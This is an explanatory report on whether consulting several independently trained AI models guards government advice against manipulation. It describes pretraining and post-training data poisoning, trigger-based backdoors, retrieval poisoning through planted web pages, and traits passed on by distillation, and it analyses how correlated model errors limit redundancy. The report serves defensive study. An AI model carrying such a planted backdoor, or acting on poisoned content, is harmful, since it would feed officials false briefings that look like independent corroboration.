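# Using several independently trained AI models to guard government advice against manipulation

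## What it means for AI advisors to be independent

Large language models are computer systems that learn from very large collections of text to answer questions in writing. Governments now use them for intelligence analysis, policy research and briefings, which gives hostile states a reason to tamper with the models' answers. One proposed defence is redundancy, in which an official asks several models from different developers the same question and compares their answers. A falsehood that reached one model might be absent from the others, and the mismatch would reveal it. This defence works only to the extent that the models are independent, meaning that whatever misleads one of them does not affect the rest.

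Suppose a ministry of transport wants to know whether a neighbouring state is preparing to close a border crossing. Its officials ask three advisors, each from a different developer. An advisor here means a model together with the instructions, search tools and documents it uses to answer officials. The neighbour is preparing to close the crossing, and its intelligence service wants the ministry to be told "no" so that lorries are still queuing when it shuts. If all three advisors answer "no", the officials will probably treat the agreement as confirmation, but if one answers "yes", somebody will probably look into it.

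Min (2025) reported for Euronews that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper he already uses ChatGPT and the French service LeChat, partly for a "second opinion". In the United States, 64% of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, according to survey figures in Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026). *AI Integrity* lists policy briefings that lean systematically towards an adversary's interests among the harms a compromised model could cause.

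### The making of a model and the points of attack

A developer first gathers text, much of it from the public web, and filters out duplicates and harmful material. The model then learns to predict this text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

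An adversary can poison pretraining data by planting content where the developer will collect it. Earlier research concentrated on established sources such as Wikipedia. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that adversaries can also use the public discussion areas of ordinary websites, although the developer's crawling and filtering determine how much of the planted text survives. Pretraining ends well before the ministry asks its question, so poisoned text cannot describe this month's customs notices, but it can shape how the model interprets them. For instance, an adversary might spend years planting commentary that the neighbour's threats to close the crossing are always a bluff.

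In post-training, the developer then shapes how the model answers by training it further on demonstrations (sample answers to imitate), preferences (judgements about which of two answers is better) and rewards for good results. Much of this material comes from hired workers or other models, and anyone involved in producing it can skew it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites experiments in which tampering with a small fraction of the demonstrations was enough to change a model's behaviour. In its own experiments, an adversary did better by splitting a fixed amount of tampering between demonstrations and preferences than by putting it all into one. The result may be a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is the name of the crossing, the advisor will behave normally in every test that leaves the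 name out.

Attackers can also interfere between the developer and the ministry. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can access. These include people who alter model files or software packages on the way to the user, and insiders with access to an advisor's instructions, stored data or settings. A disloyal contractor at the ministry could affect the answer about the crossing without altering any model.

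Retrieval, the fetching of web pages or stored documents for the model to read before it answers, requires the least access to attack. The neighbour's service can publish pages saying that the crossing will stay open and wait for the advisors' search tools to find them. Evidence on how well this works is mixed. The broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested popular chatbots on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines. But the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a monitoring group, found in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) that two models from different developers repeated contested Kremlin-aligned claims at almost the same rate, 70% and 71%. GDI chose topics that mainstream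 outlets hardly cover, which probably explains much of the gap. A minor border crossing is likely to be such a topic.

Banerjee and Aarne, who are concerned with attacks on the model itself, regard training data from either stage as the main way an attacker would compromise a leading model. For a question about current events, an attacker can act faster by publishing pages, which can go up the week before, than by poisoning training text, which has to be in place before the developer collects it.

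### Different developers, different data, different sources

People who call a set of advisors "diverse" may have any of three things in mind. The models may come from different developers, they may have learned from different training data, or the advisors may read different sources when an official asks a question. A ministry can have one of these without the others. Its three advisors might look like this:

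| Advisor | Developer | What the model learned from | What the advisor reads when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First company | Public web text, then the company's own post-training data | The live web, through a commercial search engine |
| B | Second company | Largely the same web text, then its own post-training data | The live web, through the same search engine |
| C | Third company | An open model, trained further on answers that A's model wrote | The ministry's own cables and customs reports |

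Advisors A and B come from different companies, but the same false web pages can reach both. C never receives those pages, but its model was trained on answers from A's model, so a bias that someone planted in A's model during post-training may have passed to C.

Distillation is a common way of training in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, distilled its R1 model into versions of Qwen and Llama, two other developers' model families (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026, *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*). Independent enthusiasts have also trained open models from five developers on outputs attributed to a single Claude model. Distillation can pass on traits that are invisible in the student's training text, so inspecting that text may not show what the student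 inherited.

Even the developer's name doesn't always show who trained a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how different companies sometimes carry out different stages of one model's training, and how a company may sell a chatbot that runs on another company's model. A prime minister who consults two services therefore learns little from their brands alone about whether the underlying models were trained independently.

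Now suppose the ministry adds a second copy of A's model that reads only the cables. This copy would escape the false pages that fool A and B, but it would add no protection against poisoned pretraining text, because it has the same developer and training as A. How independent a set of advisors is therefore depends on the attack, and a ministry has to check each shared channel separately. A shared channel is any dataset, vendor, recipe or source through which one act of tampering can reach several advisors. Engineers call the result a common-mode failure.

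Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a measure that fits this view. They judge the diversity of a set of models by how differently the models fail, rather than how differently they were built, and count the smallest number of distinct attacks that compromises a chosen share of the set. Their measure concerns doctored inputs, but the same count applies to the border crossing. If false web pages lead A and B to answer "no", and a forged customs report does the same to C, the adversary needs two attacks to change all three answers, although the ministry is paying three developers.

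### Honest error and manipulation

Advisors also make mistakes that nobody planned. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes ordinary inaccuracy from an integrity violation, in which an attacker makes a system's outputs serve the attacker's objective. One form is targeted poisoning, which is aimed at only a few chosen cases.

Advisors that have not been manipulated tend to make their mistakes on hard questions. The signs of a closure may be faint, or may appear only in a language that is rare in the training data, and three such advisors could all miss them. Researchers often have no separate measure of difficulty and have to infer it from the results. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) describes the difficult questions as "precisely the ones that many models get wrong". Three wrong answers about the crossing are therefore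 weak evidence of an adversary.

A manipulator chooses which questions a model gets wrong, and may choose easy ones. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using a false claim that had circulated on Facebook. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The researchers further trained a model on text that included 100 passages from the misleading posts, which made up less than 2% of the total. They trained comparison models on corrected posts or on neutral text, then asked each model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

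Models trained on the false posts falsely stated that there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. The claim was most common in public briefings, which are what the ministry would ask for. It appeared in seven of nine briefings from the models trained on the false posts and in none from the comparison models. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The experiment is small, and its three training runs varied (5, 2 and 8 false answers out of 12), so the exact rate should carry little weight.

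A ministry that compares its AI advisors' scores on a general exam learns how often they make ordinary mistakes, but almost nothing about whether one has been trained to give false answers on a particular subject. In a separate test, Tian and Rizoiu trained one model on false statements about capital cities and another, in otherwise identical training, on the true capitals. They then gave both 14,042 questions from a standard academic benchmark. The model trained on false statements scored 0.31 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could explain. Both scored about four points below the original model, so nearly all the decline came from the extra training itself rather than the false statements.

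Planted errors are not perfectly contained, however. The same researchers built a guessing game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from the model's yes-or-no answers. In one model, Gemma-2-9B, false training raised picks of the planted capital by 10.3 percentage points but cut overall accuracy by 26.4 points, so many of the new errors were other wrong cities. A defender can look for these extra errors, provided the tests come close enough to the target. But a model that answers a direct question correctly may still act on the planted error. Two small models still ranked the true capital first for some countries when asked directly. In the smaller model, those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 decisions that switched from the true capital to the planted one. By analogy, an advisor might report the closure correctly when asked about it and still recommend that the ministry leave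 its freight routes as they are.

### The case for diversity, and the doubt

Supporters of diversity start from the premise that any single model is hard to certify. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, argue that it may be more realistic to expect some fraction of independently developed models to be safe, without knowing which ones. If a rule gives a safe answer as long as two out of three advisors are sound, an adversary would have to plant the same backdoor in at least two of them. For the neighbour's service, that could mean infiltrating two vendors or poisoning two training corpora, and each attempt could fail or be discovered.

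Agreement between unrelated models also has some value as evidence. If two models give the same answer and one is malicious, the other still reached that answer independently. A campaign that manipulates only some of the advisors leaves them in disagreement. The procedure that Kalai and colleagues propose withholds an answer when the models agree too little; a ministry whose advisors disagree this much could send someone to look at the crossing. The procedure also discards a brilliant answer that only one model gives. Kalai and colleagues accept this because the outstanding model in a set might also be the malicious one.

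They acknowledge limits to the argument. If every model gives an unsafe answer, the combined answer will be unsafe too. Some jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break its own safety rules, work on many models regardless of who trained them. Harmless models may also write so differently that the procedure often returns nothing.

The main doubt is whether separately trained models are independent. *Scaling Sameness* (2026), by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, argues that models from different providers can share data, architectures and techniques, and therefore the same blind spots. "In a monoculture, systemic failure presents as successful corroboration." If one campaign fools three advisors into answering "no", their answers look exactly like three honest answers of "no". Supporters rely on disagreement between advisors as a warning, but there is none when the manipulation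 succeeds completely.

Both sides accept that a second or third advisor adds protection only to the extent that the advisors fail separately. They disagree about how many failures today's models share, which is difficult to measure. Good models often agree because they are often right, and they can err together on hard questions without having a common flaw. A claim that they agree too much needs a baseline for how much agreement to expect, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* found that the conclusion can change drastically with the baseline and the set of models compared. Such measurements also mostly record accidental errors, and two models that get different exam questions wrong might still have read the same poisoned page.

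A ministry can usually learn who sells a model, and it can decide what its AI advisors read. It is much harder to find out what data the models were trained on because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' disclosure of training data is limited and inconsistent.

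## How much protection a second or third advisor adds

Software engineers tried the same defence decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification. The system runs every version on the same input, and a voter passes on the majority output. Some systems used only two versions and treated a mismatch as an alarm. On the Airbus A310, the software for the slats and flaps disconnected itself when the outputs of its two programs differed by more than a set amount. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed.

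The approach was attractive because if each version of a program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are unrelated, two versions fail together on only one input in a million. Some advocates concluded that the individual programs could be less reliable, and so cheaper, because voting would make up for their faults.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that the failures were unrelated, because people working separately on a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes how they tested this. They had 27 students at two American universities independently write the same program, which read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.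 Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, we would expect only about 126 such inputs.

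Students at opposite ends of the country made the same errors. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one program checked only one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line.

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and three of his former students. They objected that the programmers had worked casually, that the problem was too small and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

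*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults misses some shared failures. The UCLA group had not published the failure data needed to test independence. Critics had also called the programmers' work casual, but one participant with more than ten years of professional experience made errors that caused failures on the same inputs as those of a student with none. For *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics later collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities. According to the reply, this group also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently.

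The reply is convincing on independence. It leaves open how large the overlap would be in other programs, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that their result made N-version programming useless. By the figures in their reply, a three-version system failed on average on about 40 inputs in a million, against 700 for a single program. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the system would have failed on about one. Redundancy therefore helped a great deal, though far less than it would have if failures had been independent. It also didn't help every time. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

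*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Of the agents' programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 inputs in a million, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Several of the agents made the same geometrical mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages, although none of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed. Majority votes among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of all the single-program failures came from one bad program, which any two sound programs can outvote. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their programs failed on each of those inputs.

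In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a similar shortfall across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30%.

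### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Keeping teams apart cannot make their failures independent, for a reason that Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, set out mathematically. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two teams that never communicate both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

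mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate we would expect if the models failed independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so the models fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose the transport ministry has two advisors. Each is wrong 5% of the time on nine questions out of ten, and 55% of the time on the remaining tenth, which are hard. Each advisor is then wrong on 10% of questions overall. Both are wrong on 3.25%, more than three times the 1% that independence predicts, even though the only link between their errors is that both find the same questions hard. An adversary can exploit this by making easy questions hard. For example, planted pages about an obscure border crossing could cause most advisors, whoever built them, to get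 a question about it wrong.

Adding advisors can make a majority vote worse. On the hard tenth of questions, each advisor is more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. With the numbers above, and if the advisors otherwise err independently, a vote among five is wrong on 6.0% of yes-or-no questions. As more advisors join, the error rate rises towards the 10% of a single advisor. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a similar case in which seven versions of a program did best. Seven isn't a general optimum, because they had no measurements of how difficulty varies in real programs and had to assume a distribution.

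*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the two functions. The covariance is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. If the hardest tenth of questions for one advisor did not overlap with the hardest tenth for the other, both would be wrong on only 0.75% of questions, which is lower than if their errors were independent. An advisor that reads the web and one that reads only the ministry's cables might come close to this on some subjects.

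Littlewood, Popov and Strigini knew of no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. They do think deliberate differences usually help, because what is hard for one method is rarely exactly what is hard for another. But a second method much less reliable than the first can cancel the gain, and in two-out-of-three voting a mixture of methods can do worse than a single method. Small differences may achieve little. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), who analysed the faults behind the coincident failures, concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would not have prevented many of those faults.

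### How many errors a second advisor exposes

Difficulty functions are almost impossible to measure, since estimating one takes many independent attempts at every question. The overlap between two particular advisors is much easier to measure. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) defines false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim, and calculates it from the models' error rates and the correlation between their errors. The error rates, p1 and p2, are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. The error correlation, ρ, runs from 0 when the mistakes are unrelated to 1 when they are identical.

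For each false claim, write 1 if an advisor accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. The first advisor's scores have a mean of p1 and a standard deviation of √(p1(1−p1)), and likewise for the second. The covariance of the two sets of scores is the rate of false agreement minus p1·p2. By the definition of correlation, it is also ρ times the two standard deviations. Setting these equal gives

false agreement = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

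If both advisors accept 10% of false claims, the results are as follows:

| Error correlation ρ | Both accept the false claim | Share of the first advisor's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Using one way of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found average values of 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. At either value, a second advisor still exposes more than half of the first one's errors.

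An advisor's accuracy matters as much as its independence. Lowering the correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement by 0.9 percentage points. The ministry would get the same reduction by keeping the more correlated pair and cutting each advisor's error rate from 10% to about 8%. If it replaced the second advisor with a less correlated one that accepts 20% of false claims, false agreement would rise to 5.1%. A ministry that chooses a weak model only because it comes from an unfamiliar developer may therefore be less protected.

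### Three or more advisors

Each further advisor adds less than the one before. A formula from survey statistics converts a set of k advisors into an effective number, meaning how many fully independent advisors would carry the same information:

effective number = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. The formula follows from the fact that averaging cancels less noise when errors are correlated. At ρ = 0.26, two advisors are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, three to 2.0 and ten to 3.0. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 3.8 here, however many advisors the ministry adds. Kohli (2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and found that they were equivalent to two independent ones.

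The effective number is a reasonable guide to how much noise a panel averages away, but a poor guide to the all-wrong rate β, the share of questions on which every advisor is wrong and no disagreement can warn the officials. With two advisors, the error rates and ρ determine β. Three advisors can produce eight patterns of right and wrong answers, and the frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, which leaves seven unknowns. The three error rates and three pairwise correlations give only six equations, so they generally don't determine β.

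To see how much the missing equation matters, suppose that three advisors each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and that each pair has 33 errors in common. If those 33 questions are the same for every pair, all three advisors are wrong on them and β is 3.3%. If each pair shares a separate set of 33, at least one advisor is right on every question and β is zero. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

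The better case for the ministry depends on how its officials use the answers. If they investigate every disagreement, they miss 33 errors in the first case and none in the second. If they follow the majority, they get 33 questions wrong in the first case and 99 in the second, which is hardly better than with a single advisor.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine β, the rate at which all the models are wrong on the same question. Chen also shows that no rule that picks one of the models' answers can be right more often than 1−β. In one set of mathematics problems, 67 models were all wrong more than twice as often as would be expected from their pairwise correlations.

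A ministry therefore has to measure directly how often all its advisors are wrong together. To be 99% confident that this rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 4,600 test questions without a joint error, by the standard calculation that Littlewood and colleagues give for rare failures. For much rarer failures, such as those that aircraft makers must rule out, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could establish independence. Even 4,600 questions without a joint error would measure only ordinary mistakes, because an attacker can choose a subject that the test leaves out.

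### When one attack reaches several advisors

Nuclear engineers have a simple model, the beta-factor method, for a single event that disables several safeguards at once. Their industry has led the study of such common-cause failures, according to Rausand and Lundteigen in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains that the method divides each component's failure rate into two parts, one from the common cause and one from the component's own random failures. Beta is the common cause's share of the failure rate, not the all-wrong rate. The model assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states.

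The same model works for a shared channel. Suppose an adversary has a 10% chance of controlling any one advisor's answers about the border crossing. If the ministry has three advisors and the adversary must attack each separately, the chance of controlling all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose half of each advisor's risk comes from a channel that all three share, such as a common search engine. A successful attack on that channel compromises all three at once, so the chance of controlling all three rises to about 5%. Each advisor's risk is still 10%, but the risk of a unanimous false answer is about 50 times higher.

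| Advisors under the adversary's control | One advisor | Three advisors, separate attacks | Three advisors, half of each risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10% | 27% | 19% |
| At least two | n/a | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three | n/a | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Three advisors give the adversary more targets, so the chance of controlling at least one rises from 10% to 27% (top row), or to 19% with the shared channel, where attacks tend to succeed together. The ministry's security therefore also depends on how officials combine the answers. If they act on any single advisor's warning, the ministry is easier to manipulate than it was with one advisor. If they follow the majority, the adversary must control two. If they act only on unanimous answers and investigate everything else, the adversary must control all three to plant a falsehood, but can still waste the investigators' time by controlling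 one.

A fourth advisor on the same shared channel would leave the 5% chance of losing every advisor almost unchanged. If the ministry instead moved one of its three advisors off the channel, and that advisor still had a 10% risk of its own, the chance of losing all three would fall to about 0.5%. Under these assumptions, one advisor beyond the reach of the common attack reduces the risk more than any number of additional advisors within its reach.

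The 5-point figure is invented, and a ministry would struggle to find a real one. The nuclear model treats common causes as accidents that happen at a steady rate, whereas an adversary who learns that three advisors share a search engine will concentrate on it. The model also assumes that a successful attack on the channel captures every advisor, although some might read a planted page and reject it. The model is more useful for comparing arrangements of advisors than for predicting how often an attack will succeed.

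## How often models from different developers make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest studies of how far models' errors overlap. It compares the recorded answers of 349 models, mostly open ones, to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It also compares the answers of 71 models, many of them proprietary, to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford University.

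Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On HELM, where every question has four options, the figures were 60% and 33%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than they would have by chance.

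Matching errors are the dangerous ones for the transport ministry, because two different wrong answers would still show up as a disagreement. The match rate measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It is not an error correlation, because it doesn't measure how often both are wrong.

Kim and colleagues also examined which pairs of models match most often. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised the match rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. In their regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average match about 13 points more often than two average models, even if different companies built them.

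On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and those questions made up about 22% of the test. By comparison, two Llama models, one of them based on the other, matched on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the Google and Writer models. Perhaps one company built on the other's model, or both drew on a common source. Either way, a ministry that bought both would not have gained a second independent opinion.

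Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link between accuracy and overlap using a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they were unrelated. On yes-or-no questions, unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of them, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If two models with these accuracies agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that a model gives to each option instead of only its first choice.

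Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks. The researchers also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. If a ministry asked one model to check another's briefing, the checker would probably be similarly lenient towards errors that both would make.

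### When every model on a panel is wrong

For larger sets of models, how often all of them are wrong matters more than how often any two are wrong together. Kohli measured this all-wrong rate for the nine-model panel mentioned earlier, which covered seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answers were unusually good because a hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct.

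The effective number of advisors was 2.18. All nine models were right on 290 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine models with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94% if they had voted independently. Changing the wording of the question or the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

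Of the 51 pairs that every model missed, 29 received the same wrong answer from all nine. On the other 22, the models must have split between the two wrong labels, so anyone comparing their answers would have seen a conflict. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs in total, and 290 of those answers were right. Unanimity was therefore some evidence that an answer was correct, since unanimous answers were right 91% of the time, against 63% for the majority answer when at least one model dissented. But one in eleven unanimous answers was wrong, whereas nine independent models would have been wrong on about one in 5,000.

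Human annotators appear to be more independent. Kohli estimated the effective number of independent annotators in a panel of ten people at 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset. But the comparison favours the humans, because the answer key was their own majority opinion. If most annotators misread an item in the same way, their misreading would have counted as the right answer, and any model that avoided it would have been marked wrong.

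Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including newer models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and many small, cheap ones. All 67 failed on 17 (5.2%) of 330 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of AI models predicted that all would fail on about 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen also drew smaller sets at random and found that the gap between the predicted and actual rates widened as sets grew, so a ministry with three AI advisors should see only a small gap. It should still expect all three to fail together at least as often as the full set, because any three of the 67 models fail on the same 17 problems and probably on others that at least one of the remaining 64 solves.

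The format of the questions changed the result. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least one of 52 models answered each of 130 questions correctly. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to answer in their own words. All 18 were wrong on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. When many models answer a multiple-choice question, they are very unlikely to all be wrong, because some model will pick the right option by luck. If 52 models guessed at random, the chance that all of them would miss a four-option question is less than one in a million.

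The two versions also differ in the number of models, and a set of 18 is more likely to fail together than a set of 52. The free-text figure also depends on the marking, which Chen gave to a panel of five models. The all-wrong rate fell to 3.8% if one marker's approval was enough to count an answer as correct, and rose to 24.1% if all five had to approve. Officials rarely give their advisors a list of options, so the free-text result is the better guide to their situation. Even when every free-text answer is wrong, the answers can differ from one another, and that disagreement can still alert officials to a problem.

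### How much a different developer helps

Several of these researchers compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. The table gives the average error correlation for each.

| Test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed subjects | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
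| Gorbett and colleagues, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Pairing models from different families lowers the correlation in every row of the table, but never by much. Copies of the same model are considerably more correlated. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In one of Chen's tests, repeated answers from a single model had a correlation of 0.80, against 0.42 between different models. These figures come from different tests, but they suggest that most of the gain comes from adding a different model, and that choosing one from another developer adds relatively little.

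Some pairs don't follow the average trend. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all combined models from different developers: Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

Gorbett and colleagues examined the effect of the lower correlation by testing 15 downloadable models from five families on true and false claims from five datasets. The figures in the table come from probes, simple classifiers that the researchers trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's internal activity. With the first probe, false agreement was 9.8% for pairs within a family and 8.9% for pairs across families. With the second, it was 8.4% within a family and 8.9% across families.

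Part of the reason is that two families contributed only one model each. Those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, the second probe showed 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs. The first still showed a gain of about one point, but it disappeared in pairs of similar-sized models. About half of all false agreement came from the models' error rates alone, which changing family does not reduce. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a ministry would learn far more from testing the models it plans to use than from counting developers.

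In the same experiment, the less accurate model in each pair disagreed with an average of 39% to 43% of the false claims that the more accurate model had accepted, depending on the probe. Comparing their answers would have exposed those mistakes. The share is lower than the 58% to 67% calculated earlier for two advisors that each accept 10% of false claims, probably because many of the real models made more errors than that and the two models in a pair often differed in accuracy.

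Chen found some direct evidence that diversity improves answers as well as exposing errors. Using six models of similar accuracy, Chen compared combinations of three different models with three separate answers from the best one. The combinations were right 2.7 percentage points more often on average and did better in all 60 splits of the data. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Chen describes the effect as supported in one setting but not established.

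Similar accuracy among the models matters because weak models can outvote strong ones. When Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models of mixed quality, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on hard questions, and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. Dissenting models in a large set can still be useful if officials investigate disagreements instead of counting votes. The best model in the mathematics test got 16.4% of the problems wrong, and on about two-thirds of those, at least one other model had the right answer.

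### Why the errors overlap

The least worrying explanation is that some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, which shares an author with the study by Kim and colleagues, reanalyses both leaderboards with a method that exam designers use. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, uses these to predict how often each model should be right, and checks whether any correlation remains. On HELM, hardly any remained, and some pairs of models had slightly negative correlations.

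But the method infers difficulty from the same models' answers, so a mistake that all the models share looks the same as a hard question. When the researchers ran the analysis on OpenAI's models alone, they found no excess correlation, even though these models presumably share much of their training. Excess correlation appeared only as the researchers added models from other developers, whose right answers showed that the questions were not hard for everyone. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of overlap. The evidence was clearer for the more varied Hugging Face models, which fell into two clusters that matched who had built them rather than what subjects they were good at.

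Kohli measured difficulty independently of the models, using the disagreement among the hundred annotators. This measure accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the items more finely. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. Goel and colleagues also found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Models may struggle with sentences that people find easy, so these results probably understate the role of difficulty, but they still make it unlikely that difficulty explains most of the overlap.

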